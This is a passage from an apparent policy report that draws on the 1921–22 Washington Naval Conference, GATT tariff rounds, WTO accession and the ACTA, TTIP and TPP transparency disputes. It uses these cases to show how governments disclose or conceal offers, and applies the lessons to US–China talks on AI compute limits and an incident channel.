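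The two governments' priorities are clearer from their decisions on chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms can rent computing power. Bessent said that China could still buy, under licence, the H200, a second-tier chip made by the American company Nvidia, but that Chinese firms had placed few orders because they were trying to develop their own. He thought that they were "probably many years behind". China has not given the United States a baseline declaration that could be used to test that guess. An American negotiator who believed it might see little reason to make concessions in return for a limit on Chinese compute, while a Chinese negotiator with better information might think the two sides were much closer.

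Several basic facts about the incident channel also remain undisclosed. When the White House announced the channel, Berkowitz noted that it was unclear how serious an incident would have to be for either side to use it, and what each side would then tell the other. Neither government's published account identifies the officials who would send or receive an alert. The two sides also haven't proposed any limits on compute, capabilities or deployment for the dialogue to discuss.

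Some of this reticence is reasonable. If the alert threshold were published, each government would know how large an incident it could keep to itself. But the two governments could exchange the threshold and the names of the responsible offices in confidence without exposing any data centres, and they may already have done so. Unless they had agreed when to use the channel, it would be of little help in an emergency.

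The presidents planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026. In November, AsiaOne expected that meeting to settle the tariff cuts and the future of the two countries' trade truce, and its report mentioned no further agreement on AI.

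## The Washington Naval Conference, 1921–22: an opening offer made in public

Neither the United States nor China has publicly named a limit on AI that it would accept. Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, did this for warships when he opened the Washington Naval Conference on 12 November 1921. He announced in open session which battleships the United States would scrap and which ones Britain and Japan should scrap in return. Japan tried to keep its position confidential, but American codebreakers were reading the cables between Tokyo and its delegation.

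The three countries were competing to build capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers), and the cost was becoming hard to bear. Japan's naval construction took as much as a third of its national budget, according to Markle's 1985 master's thesis, *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference*, which reconstructs the talks largely from deciphered Japanese cables.

### Secret until the first session

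Hughes sent Britain and Japan informal invitations in July 1921. Lord Curzon, the British foreign secretary, wanted a preliminary meeting in London, which might have forced the Americans to discuss their ideas early. Hughes insisted on a single conference in Washington, and by mid-August Curzon had given up. When the Japanese ambassador pressed for an agenda in September, Hughes offered broad topics such as China's railways but did not reveal the naval plan.

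At home, Hughes shared the plan only with President Harding, his three fellow delegates and a few naval advisers. The navy's official advice would have misled anyone who saw it, because its General Board wanted a fleet twice the size of Japan's and fortified bases across the Pacific. On the opening day, delegates expected a speech of welcome. The offer "stunned" them, according to Associated Press' *Hughes Thrills Arms Delegates* (1921). The Japanese had not settled on guidelines for a naval ratio.

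The Senate printed both opening speeches and the full plan as Harding and Hughes (1921), in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*. Its main terms for capital ships were these:

| | New ships to abandon | Older ships to scrap | Tonnage removed | Ships kept | Tonnage kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 15 under construction | 15 | 845,740 | 18 | 500,650 |
| **Britain** | 4 planned | 19, some already gone | 583,375 | 22 | 604,450 |
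| **Japan** | 7 under construction or in preparation, 8 planned | 10 | 448,928, without the 8 planned ships | 10 | 299,700 |

The Associated Press counted 66 ships because it left out the 12 that Britain and Japan had only planned. Hughes identified the rest by name or class. Japan, for instance, would lose the *Mutsu*, which it had already launched, and the *Tosa* and *Kaga*, which it was still building.

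Hughes proposed that no country start another capital ship for ten years. After that, the United States and Britain could each replace ships up to a total of 500,000 tons and Japan up to 300,000, a ratio of 10:10:6. He proposed the same ratio for smaller vessels. The United States and Britain, for example, could each have 90,000 tons of submarines and Japan 54,000. He left the limits for France and Italy to be discussed later.

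Hughes based the ratio on existing strength because he thought governments arguing from their own needs would raise their claims without end. This choice also removed most of the need for a data exchange, because large warships are difficult to hide. Hughes told the delegates that "the essential facts are sufficiently known".

### Why the offer was hard to refuse

Hughes's offer only partly meets Fearon's test, which is that a less serious government would not have made the same offer. The United States had already spent more than $330 million on the 15 new ships, but it would scrap them only if the others agreed, so an insincere government could have made a similar speech in the hope of a refusal. That would have been a considerable risk, because Britain and Japan could have tested the offer by accepting it, and Hughes had named the ships and proposed that the reduced fleets be in place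 three months after an agreement.

Refusing would have hurt them too. Japan's chief delegate, the navy minister Baron Kato Tomosaburo, warned Tokyo on 1 December that if the talks failed, a building race would leave Japan with less than the 60 per cent it was resisting. Japanese diplomats also worried repeatedly that the world would blame Japan for a failure. A confidential offer with the same figures would have put much less pressure on them.

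Hughes gave up room to bargain by making his opening offer in public. He could not open with the navy's demand for a two-to-one advantage over Japan and then settle for less. When Japan treated his 10:6 ratio as a starting point and asked for 10:7, he had to either concede publicly or refuse to move, and he refused. On 27 November he told his ambassador in Tokyo, Charles Warren, that tampering with the proposal would only turn American opinion against Japan.

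The American sacrifice may also have been smaller than it looked. Before the conference, Elihu Root, another delegate, asked the two senators on the delegation whether Congress would pay for the navy's plans, and they told him there was no chance. Hughes therefore publicised his offer but concealed the lack of support in Congress, which might have encouraged Japan to wait.

### Reading Tokyo's instructions

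Japan was less successful at concealing its reservation point. Herbert Yardley's codebreaking bureau in New York, known as the American Black Chamber and funded by the State and War Departments, had broken Japan's diplomatic codes by early 1920. According to the U.S. Army, the bureau deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages over a few months around the conference. Hughes received the results between a day and two weeks late.

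The decisive cable left Tokyo on 28 November. It instructed the delegates to avoid any "clash" with the United States and Britain and gave them four positions, in order of preference:

1. a ratio of 10:7;
2. a ratio of 10:6.5;
3. a ratio of 10:6, if Japan could keep the *Mutsu* in place of an older ship, the *Settsu*, and the powers agreed to reduce or freeze their Pacific fortifications;
4. Hughes's original 10:6, which the delegates were to avoid if possible.

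The intercepts also undercut Japan's claims about its domestic constraints. On 2 December Kato told Hughes that the demand for 10:7 had originated in Tokyo and that the government and parliament supported it, but an intercepted cable of 16 November indicated that the delegation had proposed the figure itself. In another cable, a few days after the meeting, Tokyo admitted that it had "guided certain suitable Japanese newspapers" to support 10:7. In Putnam's terms, Japan was making its win-set look smaller than it was, and Hughes could see this from the cables.

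Tokyo dropped the demand for 10:7 on 10 December.

### What Japan obtained in return

Japan kept the *Mutsu*, after an argument over whether it had finished building her. Some accounts date her commissioning to 12 November and others to 1 December, and Hughes's experts considered her incomplete. The negotiators therefore had to agree on what counted as existing strength, even for objects as conspicuous as battleships. Under the settlement of 15 December, the United States would keep two newer battleships in place of the *Delaware* and *North Dakota*. Britain would build two new ships of 35,000 tons and then scrap four older ones. By conceding one ship to Japan, Hughes left all three navies with more modern fleets than he had proposed.

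As a further concession, the United States and Britain agreed not to add to their fortifications in the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. Kato had told Arthur Balfour, the chief British delegate, that the Japanese public saw reported American spending on the islands "as an American menace". Kato later described the freeze as "very advantageous to the national defence of Japan". Hughes could not have built major fortifications in the Philippines or Guam anyway, because Congress was not going to pay for them, but the Japanese government apparently did not know this.

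The three delegations announced the freeze on 15 December, before they had worked out what it covered. Their joint statement exempted "the islands composing Japan proper", which Kato had deliberately left undefined. Tokyo thought this included Amami-Oshima and the Ogasawara (Bonin) islands, while Hughes and Balfour did not. When Balfour proposed on 10 January to replace the statement with a zone bounded by latitude and longitude, Tokyo objected that it could not change published wording without angering the Japanese public. The argument lasted until 30 January. Japan gave way on both island groups and on Okinawa, and the United States accepted limits on the Aleutians. The negotiators might have avoided most of this dispute by keeping the text confidential for a few more weeks.

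### How much the decrypts mattered

The U.S. Army says the decrypts gave American negotiators a powerful position because they revealed the lowest ratio Japan would accept. Some popular histories of codebreaking go further. According to Markle, Ladislas Farago implied that Hughes's success depended essentially on the intercepts, and Ronald Lewin thought Hughes had only to wait for the Japanese to give in. Markle concluded that the decrypts mainly confirmed a plan that Hughes had made before the conference and hardly changed during it.

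The dates support Markle. The day before Tokyo sent its list of fallback positions, Hughes told Warren that he would stand by the 10:6 ratio. Warren had already advised on 23 November that there was no reason to make Kato great concessions. Kato himself told Balfour about the link with fortifications on 1 December, and agreed that Balfour could tell Hughes.

Still, consistency is weak evidence that the intercepts made no difference. They may be the reason Hughes stayed firm through two weeks of deadlock, when a less well-informed negotiator might have settled for 10:6.5. On an American allowance of 500,000 tons, the extra half point would have given Japan only 25,000 more tons, less than one new battleship of the maximum size. The decrypts probably gave Hughes confidence that he could refuse it without wrecking the conference.

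Yardley revealed the operation in a book in 1931, after the State Department had closed his bureau. William Friedman, the army's leading codebreaker, believed the book had worsened relations with Japan. Any government that sends its delegation a ranked list of fallback positions risks having it intercepted, and those negotiating over AI would be obvious targets.

### Two senators on the delegation

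Woodrow Wilson took no senators to the Paris peace conference, and the Senate later rejected the Treaty of Versailles. Harding put two senators on his four-member delegation: Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican leader who had fought Wilson's treaty, and Oscar Underwood, the leader of the Democratic minority. They knew the American offer before foreign governments did and could tell Hughes what Congress would support. Briefing two senators also carried much less risk of a leak than briefing the whole Senate.

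The powers signed the naval treaty on 6 February 1922. Four days later Harding delivered it to the Senate with the conference's other agreements and, according to his *Address to the Senate Laying Before it a Group of Treaties* (Harding, 1922), complete minutes of the plenary sessions. The Senate's debate of 29 March, recorded in the Congressional Record (1922), was mostly about which party deserved the credit. Pat Harrison, a Democrat from Mississippi, said that nobody on his side had criticised the conference while it was meeting. Joseph France of Maryland promised, "I shall vote against this treaty if I vote alone", and cast the only opposing vote when the Senate approved it by 74 to 1.

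Lodge and Underwood could not guarantee such a result. Five days earlier the Senate had approved the conference's Four-Power Treaty, in which the signatories agreed to respect one another's Pacific islands, by only 67 votes to 27. Most Democrats opposed it, although their own leader had helped to negotiate it. Harrison objected mainly that it amounted to an alliance, but also that the invitation to the conference had not mentioned one. By then the naval offer had been public for more than four months, and senators had had time to get used to it.

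Several senators who voted for the naval treaty thought it did too little. Negotiators had dropped Hughes's proposed limits on submarines, cruisers and destroyers, except for a cap on the size of individual cruisers. William Borah of Idaho, whose resolution had helped bring about the conference, said the treaty would be a disaster if anyone took it for a finished programme. John Sharp Williams of Mississippi read out a magazine's estimate that the treaty would reduce the American fleet's existing capital-ship tonnage by only 4,000 tons and allow it to add 135,000 tons of aircraft carriers. On that estimate, the main saving came from ships the three countries would no longer build.

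### Notification without inspection

Hughes's plan required each government to tell the others promptly when it authorised, began or completed a replacement ship, and when it scrapped the old one. Governments also had to report the new ship's displacement. Neither the plan nor the final treaty, which entered into force in August 1923, provided for inspection. Inspection was probably unnecessary for checking the number of battleships, because each took years to build in a yard that foreign naval attachés could watch.

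Other governments could not judge a ship's weight or performance so easily from outside. Japan and Italy later built cruisers heavier than the treaty's limit of 10,000 tons, and the other parties had no right to board and measure them. The United States continued to rely on codebreaking. Markle recounts that American naval codebreakers discovered the new speed of the *Nagato*, a battleship Japan had kept under the treaty and later modernised. The US Navy then designed new battleships to be slightly faster.

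The treaty ended because Japan withdrew, not because countries cheated. Japan gave notice at the end of 1934, and the limits lapsed two years later. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* attributes this to the Depression and the rise of naval officers such as Kato Kanji, who wanted a better ratio or outright parity. Inspectors could have caught the overweight cruisers, but they could not have kept in power the Japanese leaders who had accepted the 10:6 ratio.

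## Tariff rounds and WTO accession: how confidential offers are exchanged

Hughes announced his whole offer on the first day and then had little room to change it. Trade negotiators have mostly made their offers in confidence since 1947, when 23 governments negotiated the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Under GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), governments tell each other what they want, make offers, revise or withdraw them for months, and publish the results at the end. Governments held eight rounds of talks under GATT on tariffs, which are taxes on imports, between 1947 and 1994.

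GATT's most-favoured-nation rule requires a government that lowers a tariff for one member to lower it for all. A handbook by the WTO secretariat describes members that gave something in return for a concession as having "paid" for it. The other members get the same lower tariff without giving anything, so every government has some reason to wait for another to make the first offer.

### From request list to signed schedule

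In the early rounds, governments used the request-offer procedure, in which each first lists what it wants from the others and then what it will give. *Tariff Negotiations and Renegotiations under the GATT and the WTO* (Hoda, 2001) reconstructs the procedure from GATT and WTO archives. For the round at Torquay, in England, governments had to exchange their customs tariffs and import statistics by 22 November 1949. Preliminary request lists were due by 15 January 1950 and final ones by 15 June. Offers were due on 28 September, the first day of the conference.

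A typical request named a product, its current tariff and the tariff the requesting country wanted. In principle, governments could request cuts only on products for which they were, alone or together, the principal suppliers. Without this rule, an importing country might lower a tariff in return for a small supplier's concession, and the largest supplier could benefit most without conceding anything.

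Delegations then met in pairs. Each tried to balance what it gave against what it received, but GATT had no official way to measure this. In the Kennedy Round of 1964–67, some governments counted a 25 per cent cut on $10 million of trade as equal to a 50 per cent cut on $5 million. They also considered the benefits they expected from deals between other countries. When two delegations agreed, they sent the secretariat a joint list of concessions, and each government later combined all its concessions into a single schedule. In the Kennedy and Tokyo Rounds, delegations checked these schedules against the bilateral lists they had initialled. They then attached the schedules to the protocol that governments signed.

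Accounts differ on who saw the offers. Hoda wrote that both request and offer lists went to every participating government. Bagwell, Staiger and Yurukoglu (2015), in *Multilateral Trade Bargaining*, noted that the rules at Annecy in 1949 required governments to make their opening offers known to all participants, but the Torquay rules no longer emphasized this. On their reading, only the two governments concerned knew the offers at Torquay until they reported the outcome to the secretariat. Their account is probably the better guide to Torquay because they worked from the declassified bargaining records.

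Legislatures and the public waited longer. In November 1950 the British trade minister told Parliament that he would publish a report on Torquay once the negotiations had ended (Hansard, 1950). The talks were over by the following April, but the government still could not give details because all the schedules were to stay secret until 9 May (Hansard, 1951). Members of Parliament therefore learned the terms too late to influence them.

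### Conditional offers and the right to withdraw

A government could attach conditions to an offer. In the Kennedy Round, the other major industrial countries made their chemicals offers conditional on a solution to the American Selling Price, a valuation method that Congress later refused to abolish. In the Tokyo Round of 1973–79, the United States offered textile cuts on condition that an international agreement restricting textile trade continued. The final US schedule kept a clause that would restore the old tariffs if that agreement ended.

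Governments could also withdraw an offer at any time before it became part of a final schedule. On 15 December 1993, the chairman of the Uruguay Round negotiations, which created the WTO, declared them concluded and said that governments could still add concessions but not withdraw them. The European Community withdrew concessions on trucks and non-ferrous metals anyway, arguing that the United States had retreated from its own offer. It feared that the whole bargain would unravel, so it tried to choose products that came overwhelmingly from the United States.

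These withdrawals came while governments were checking the draft schedules, between 15 February and the end of March 1994. Delegations confirmed that the promises they had obtained in bilateral talks appeared in the text. They also used this period as a final stage of bargaining, in which they removed conditions that other governments had met, withdrew some offers whose conditions had not been met, and pressed developing countries one last time to offer more.

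Article XXVIII of GATT lets a member modify or withdraw a signed concession at three-year intervals after negotiating with the main suppliers, usually by offering them a concession on something else. If they cannot agree, the member may go ahead anyway, and the suppliers may withdraw concessions of about the same value. Offering a tariff cut is less risky because the member can reverse it later.

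Governments can also make an offer conditional on how many others join. In December 1996, 28 participants declared that they would abolish tariffs on information technology products, but only if countries with about 90 per cent of world trade in those products accepted by 1 April 1997. By 26 March, 39 participants with 92.5 per cent of that trade had joined, and the agreement took effect. With this threshold, no government had to abolish its tariffs unless most of its competitors did too, and a few small exporters could stay out without blocking the agreement.

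### Tabling exceptions on the same day

The industrial countries changed the method in the Kennedy Round. Most of them started from a 50 per cent cut in all industrial tariffs, and each could list products it wanted to exempt on grounds of "overriding national interests". A government that tabled its list first would have given the others a chance to lengthen theirs, so the participants had agreed on a common date, 16 November 1964. Early that month the State Department informed American missions, in its *Circular Telegram From the Department of State to Certain Posts*, that the United States was ready to table its list that day, together with other key countries. A GATT document on the WTO website records that several countries proposed no exceptions, if others reciprocated, and that five more submitted lists.

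Only participants that had made offers took part in discussions of the lists. It is unclear whether a formal rule required states to submit their own lists before seeing the others', but the common date and restricted meetings had much the same effect.

The lists were confidential outside the talks. A British minister told Parliament on 24 November that he could not disclose what was in them, and said only that the British list was "very short" (Hansard, 1964). Some totals became public. On 17 November, *Les Six acceptent de négocier une réduction tarifaire* (Fabra, 1964) reported in Le Monde that the six members of the European Economic Community would negotiate cuts on more than 80 per cent of their industrial imports. Such a figure shows roughly how much a government is holding back, but not which industries it wants to protect.

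Each government then had to defend its exceptions before the others, in meetings that ran from 19 January to 12 February 1965. Ernest Preeg, who took part in the round, recalled that participants learned the arguments for protection, "valid and spurious", but that the lists of exceptions did not change. Governments again did the serious bargaining in pairs. Industrial countries ultimately cut tariffs on industrial products by an average of about 35 per cent.

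Tabling offers on the same date stopped governments from copying each other's exceptions in advance, but they could still respond afterwards. One participant argued that if a country had excepted 10 per cent of its industrial imports and its partner only 5 per cent, the partner should be free to withdraw concessions on another 5 per cent. In the Tokyo Round, some governments opened with no exceptions and added them after seeing what others had offered. Because offers were easy to withdraw, a government took little risk by opening generously, and the common date probably mattered less than it would have for final offers.

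### What moved at Torquay, and what did not

The Torquay records show in detail how offers changed. The round had 39 participating countries, which accounted for well over 80 per cent of world trade. Of the 666 possible pairs of negotiating parties, 588 opened talks. Bagwell and colleagues matched the product descriptions in the records to modern trade codes and studied the negotiations of the United States, which held talks with 24 partners and reached agreement with 15.

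The size of the cuts on offer hardly changed. On products where the two sides eventually agreed, the United States' partners had asked it for tariff cuts averaging about 40 per cent. It agreed to about 32 per cent, close to its first offers. The United States had asked its partners for about 30 per cent and obtained 11 per cent, also close to their first offers.

Delegations mostly bargained over which products to include. The United States offered cuts on 1,769 products and agreed to them on 1,260. Its partners offered cuts on 1,844 and agreed to them on 1,505. The United States made almost all its product offers in its opening set, so it was mainly moving a fixed set of concessions from one partner to another. Countries also offered cuts that no partner had requested, as the United States did on 412 products.

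In the abstract of the published version, Bagwell, Staiger and Yurukoglu (2020) wrote that patterns like these "suggest a lack of strategic behavior". Their explanation depends on reciprocity, which in their model means that each country's imports and exports grow by the same amount. In the sealed-offer example earlier in this report, each state shaded its figure because the figure affected the price. Strict reciprocity fixes the price at which countries exchange goods, so they only have to settle how much to trade. Suppose each government proposes a volume of trade and the smaller volume takes effect. Neither can gain by misstating its preference, because a government that asks for less than it wants may end up with too little trade, and one that asks for more may have to import too much.

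This is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite's result on mediators, because the procedure gives up some worthwhile trade. If the two governments want different volumes at the fixed price, the smaller volume takes effect, even when both governments could do better at another price.

The United States' preparations give this reading some support. President Truman approved its opening offers on 26 September 1950, two days before they were due, and according to the memorandum he received, negotiators might have to request any further concessions later. But a simpler explanation fits just as well, which is that a delegation that needs the president's approval for particular items will not change its tariff offers often.

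Governments also used tactics that do not show up in the size of the cuts. France threatened to raise some 200 tariffs it had reduced in earlier rounds, and one of its negotiators later said this had been neither necessary nor worthwhile. Many delegations waited, and The New York Times reported at the time that they tended to delay until they had some idea of how the bigger negotiations were going. The United States and Denmark exchanged first offers on 8 November 1950, changed nothing for almost five months, and reached agreement on 31 March 1951.

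Other delegations had good reason to watch the American talks with Britain, which failed partly over the low tariffs that Britain and other Commonwealth countries gave one another. Bagwell and colleagues assumed that these delegations knew of the failure by 18 February 1951, and compared the offers open to the United States on that date with those at the end of the round. The number fell from 2,282 to 1,856, excluding France and the countries whose talks had failed. The United States also became more likely to offer other countries tariff cuts on the products it had been discussing with Britain and its partners. Governments had apparently counted on gaining from an agreement whose terms they could not see. If France is included, however, the number of offers rises slightly, from 2,333 to 2,396, which weakens the evidence.

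### Three countries and two products

This example shows when a country gains by holding back. Country A buys machines from B and C, which both buy wheat from A. Each government is considering one tariff cut. If A makes its cut, its government would lose either 4 or 6 units of support from machine makers, and only A knows which.

| | Cost to the government making it | Gain to others |
|---|---|---|
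| **A cuts its machine tariff** | 4 or 6 | 5 to B and 3 to C |
| **B cuts its wheat tariff** | 2 | 5 to A |
| **C cuts its wheat tariff** | 2 | 3 to A |

If all three cut their tariffs, B gains 3, C gains 1 and A gains 4 or 2, depending on its cost. If C refuses and A's cost is 4, A still gains 1 from a deal with B alone, so it goes ahead. The most-favoured-nation rule gives C the lower machine tariff too, and C gains 3 without cutting its own tariffs. If C refuses and A's cost is 6, A would lose 1 from a deal with B alone, so it withdraws its offer and C gets nothing. C can therefore expect to gain more by refusing if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that A's cost is 4.

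B cannot do the same. C's wheat cut is worth only 3 to A, which would not cover either cost, so no deal is possible without B. This is one reason to start with the principal supplier.

Under the Torquay rules, each country would learn the following:

| Step | A learns | B learns | C learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Requests go to everyone** | B and C both want the machine tariff cut | C wants the same cut | B wants the same cut and might pay for it alone |
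| **Pairs exchange offers in private** | B will cut its wheat tariff and C will not | A will cut if it gets enough in return | A will cut if it gets enough in return |
| **A threatens to withdraw** | Whether C gives way | The deal is not yet safe | A's cost may be 6, or A may be bluffing |
| **Pairs report their results** | Nothing new | What C paid | What B paid |

As in Fearon's model, C learns little from A's threat, because A would make the same threat if its cost were 4. C would learn more if A actually withdrew, because with a cost of only 4, A would be giving up a profitable deal with B. A also does better to conclude with B and C on the same day, because C has no reason to contribute once it knows that A and B have completed their deal.

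The example leaves out an effect that discourages free riding. When B cuts its wheat tariff, it buys more wheat, which raises the price C pays. Bagwell and colleagues show that if A's and B's cuts are strictly reciprocal, this loss exactly cancels C's gain on machines. Bagwell and Staiger, in *Multilateral Trade Bargaining and Dominant Strategies*, found that honest proposals can then be each country's best strategy in a model with three countries and two goods. The Torquay records are consistent with this, since they show no sign of a major free-rider problem for the United States. C gains from holding back only to the extent that real bargains depart from strict reciprocity.

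### Joining the WTO

A country that wants to join the WTO discloses far more than the members it negotiates with do. In GATT's early years both sides made concessions, but since the Tokyo Round usually only the applicant has done so. According to a presentation for Turkmenistan by the Central Asia Regional Economic Cooperation programme (CAREC, 2020), the applicant describes its trade system in a memorandum to a working party of members, then submits an initial offer on goods and negotiates with interested members one at a time.

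The bilateral agreements normally stay confidential. The WTO secretariat combines them into a single draft schedule. If members have negotiated different tariffs on the same product, the schedule uses the lowest one, because the most-favoured-nation rule would extend it to all members anyway. Members check the draft against their own agreements before the working party adopts the full package. The published schedule shows the best terms any member obtained, but not how each negotiation went.

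The secretariat only merges deals that governments have already made and does not mediate between them. Hoda reports that some applicants granted different members negotiating rights on the same product at different tariff levels. (These rights entitle a member to negotiate if the applicant later wants to change the concession.) Some members, unable to see the others' deals, responded by obtaining a promise that their own level would be no higher than anyone else's. This lets a member settle early without worrying that a later negotiator will get better terms.

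### What depends on the nature of tariffs

Governments can keep tariff offers secret partly because the existing tariffs are public. Importers pay them at the border, and the Torquay participants exchanged full lists of them ten months before any offers were due. The early rounds also had rules against raising a tariff just before the talks in order to have something to concede, which work only if others can see what the tariff was before.

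Governments took advantage when the starting point was harder to observe. In the Uruguay Round, they had to convert quotas and other barriers to farm imports into equivalent tariffs, using domestic and foreign prices from 1986 to 1988. For many products, the tariffs in their schedules were much higher than some outside commentators calculated. A state that expected to cut its AI compute by a fixed percentage would have a similar incentive to overstate how much it had.

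Negotiators also need to choose a quantity that controls behaviour. When Poland joined GATT in 1967, its state enterprises imported according to a plan, so a lower tariff would have changed almost nothing. Poland instead promised to increase the value of its imports from members by at least 7 per cent a year.

Tariffs are also easy to divide. A delegation can remove one product from a list of hundreds without ending the talks. In 1994, the European Community could answer the United States with trucks and metals alone. Negotiators discussing a single cap on compute would have fewer small items to add or remove, though they could still vary the level of the cap and the date it took effect.

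The right to withdraw an offer is useful only if the offer can be reversed. If a government withdraws a tariff cut before signature, both sides are roughly where they started. A state could withdraw an offer to limit its AI chips in the same way, but if it had disclosed where the chips were, it could not take that information back. Conditional offers are therefore better suited to commitments than to sensitive baseline data. Simultaneous tabling can also be used for baseline data, because two states that exchanged compute totals at the same time could not adjust their figures to match each other's. Each would still need a way to verify the other's figure.

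## ACTA, TTIP and TPP: secret texts, published texts and ratification

Tariff schedules mostly concern importers and the firms that compete with them. Since the 1990s trade negotiators have also written rules on copyright, food standards and foreign investment. These affect far more people, and more of them want to read the drafts. Between 2008 and 2016 governments negotiated three such agreements and made different choices about who could see the text:

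| | What the public could read | What only chosen readers could see | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ACTA** (Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement) | Leaked drafts, an official draft from April 2010 and the final text from late 2010 | Earlier drafts | The EU signed, then its Parliament rejected the treaty |
| **TTIP** (Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership) | The EU's mandate and most of its text proposals | Joint drafts showing American positions | The EU and the United States never finished it |
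| **TPP** (Trans-Pacific Partnership) | Leaked chapters, then the full text three months before signature | Drafts during the talks | The United States signed but did not ratify |

Critics of all three blamed secrecy for the opposition they met.

### ACTA: rejected after the text was public

The EU, Japan, the United States and several other governments began formal talks on ACTA in 2008. They wanted common rules for enforcing patents, trademarks and copyright, including on the internet. For almost two years they published summaries but no text, and outsiders relied on leaks. In March 2010 the European Parliament demanded more openness, and the governments released a draft the next month. They published the final text before the end of 2010, more than a year before the EU signed it in January 2012.

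On 4 July 2012 the Parliament rejected ACTA by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions. It was the first time the Parliament had used its power under the EU's Lisbon Treaty to reject a trade agreement. Five of its committees had already advised against the treaty, and more than two million people had signed a petition, as Jasserand (2012) reports in *European Parliament*. According to the intellectual property blog IPKat (2012), the trade committee had voted 19 to 12 for rejection because it found ACTA too vague.

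Even if all 165 abstainers had voted in favour, ACTA would have lost by 478 votes to 204. Scrip's *ACTA is wrong way of protecting IP, says European Parliament* (2012) links the abstentions to the defeat of a proposal by the European People's Party, the largest group, to postpone the vote until the EU's Court of Justice had ruled on the treaty.

David Martin, the member responsible for guiding ACTA through the European Parliament, gave reasons that concerned the text itself. He repeated in a Parliament press release that the treaty was too vague and open to misinterpretation, and could therefore endanger citizens' liberties. *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors* (Juhl and Hilpert, 2019) draws on earlier research to give a different account, in which the main reasons were the secrecy of the talks and the threat to individual freedoms.

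These explanations are partly connected. ACTA's negotiators had kept most of their preparatory work confidential, so a member who worried about a vague clause could not look up what they had meant by it. The Parliament could only approve or reject the treaty, not change its wording, as Scoop's *European Parliament Rejects ACTA* (2012) notes. Publishing drafts in 2008 or 2009 would have given critics a chance to get the clauses tightened.

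### TTIP: one side publishes its proposals

The EU and the United States opened talks on TTIP in July 2013, a year after the ACTA vote. EU governments published the European Commission's negotiating mandate in October 2014, when leaked copies were already circulating. From January 2015 the Commission also put its text proposals online, but it withheld its tariff offers, as trade negotiators usually do. It could not publish American proposals without US consent, so the consolidated drafts, which set the two sides' wording next to each other, stayed confidential.

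EU law requires that the Parliament be "immediately and fully informed at all stages" of a negotiation, but Juhl and Hilpert describe how its members could examine many TTIP documents only in a secure reading room in Brussels. Some members, mostly on the left, complained that the Commission chose what to disclose and did not give everyone its negotiating positions. Germany's economics ministry opened a reading room for members of the Bundestag in early 2016. Legislators can read a draft in such a room but cannot show it to a specialist who could explain what a technical clause would do. Civil society groups had the same difficulty with the confidential drafts of the Council of Europe's AI convention.

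Greenpeace Netherlands then obtained 248 pages of the consolidated drafts and published them on Monday 2 May 2016. Some sources date the leak to 1 May because Greenpeace announced it a day early. The announcement, *Leaked text shows attempts to undermine EU environment and health protection laws* (Greenpeace, 2016), gave the publication time as 11:00 the next morning, and *Greenpeace publishes leaked TTIP documents* (Sanders, 2016) confirms that publication took place on the Monday. Greenpeace had retyped the pages in case someone had altered the original to identify the source.

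Greenpeace also gave two figures for the size of the leak, more than two-thirds of the text in its press release and about half in a question-and-answer sheet (Greenpeace, 2016). The figures may differ because they use different totals. According to the sheet, Greenpeace had 13 chapters, which is about three-quarters of the 17 it knew the two sides had consolidated but about half of the 25 to 30 it expected in the final agreement.

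The leak exposed the United States more than the EU. Ignacio Garcia Bercero, the EU's chief negotiator, told journalists that the EU positions in the documents were already well known, which was not necessarily true of the American ones, according to a report carried by Statewatch (2016). He had an interest in playing down the damage, but anyone could check his claim against the Commission's website. Because the EU had published its own proposals, a leak could reveal less about its positions. Publication had also given American negotiators a record of the EU's opening positions, while the American ones stayed confidential.

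Greenpeace drew stronger conclusions than the leaked TTIP documents supported. It objected, for example, that the text lacked a long-standing GATT rule letting countries restrict trade to protect health or conserve natural resources. But Greenpeace had only about half of the expected chapters, and the rule could have belonged in one of the others. Much of the text it did have consisted of proposals that the other side had not accepted. A government that publishes a draft with competing positions can explain which parts are still in dispute, whereas after a leak the first explanation usually comes from whoever obtained the documents.

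### Why TTIP stalled

The negotiators met for two more rounds after the leak, in July and October 2016. By then the talks were in serious trouble over substance. The EU wanted more access to American public contracts and protection for regional food names, while the United States wanted easier access to Europe's farm markets. In August Germany's economics minister, Sigmar Gabriel, said that the talks had in effect failed and that the two sides had not agreed on any of the 27 chapters in 14 rounds. The French government called for the talks to end. Donald Trump's election that November ended any prospect of a quick revival, and in 2019 EU governments declared the old mandate obsolete.

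Disclosure probably contributed to one of the disputes. The EU had planned to include investor-state dispute settlement, which lets foreign companies bring claims against governments before private arbitrators. In 2014 the Commission published its approach and asked for comments. It received about 150,000 replies, most of them hostile and many submitted through campaign groups. The next year it proposed a permanent investment court instead, which American negotiators were reluctant to accept. In Putnam's terms, the Commission had learned by publishing its approach that its win-set was smaller than it had thought. That made a deal with the United States harder, but the Commission found out before it signed something the Parliament might have rejected.

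The content of this proposal may explain more of the opposition than secrecy does. *Who settles disputes?* reports a conjoint experiment in which a representative sample of Germans compared versions of TTIP that differed in several features at once. Private arbitration was the most important source of opposition. The EU had told the public far more about this part of TTIP than about ACTA's early drafts, and people disliked what they learned.

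### TPP: cleared readers and a 60-day rule

The 12 governments negotiating the TPP published no drafts during the talks. The draft chapter that WikiLeaks obtained carried a notice that the US government had classified it. *Don't keep the Trans-Pacific Partnership talks secret* (Kaminski, 2015) pointed out that the chapter would stay classified for four years even if the talks ended without a deal.

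Members of Congress could read the drafts under restrictions. Congress wrote this access into law in June 2015 when it renewed trade promotion authority, under which it agrees to vote on a trade deal within a fixed period and without amendments. In return, the president must consult Congress and meet certain disclosure requirements. According to the Congressional Research Service (2015), the arrangement assures other governments that Congress will not rewrite a deal after they have made their final concessions. The bill passed the House by 218 votes to 206 and the Senate by 60 to 38.

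The law, US Congress' *114th Congress Public Law 26*, amounts to a staged disclosure schedule for one country's own institutions and citizens:

| When | What the government must disclose | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90 days before talks start | Notice of the talks and American objectives | Congress |
| At least 30 days before talks start | A detailed summary of the objectives | The public |
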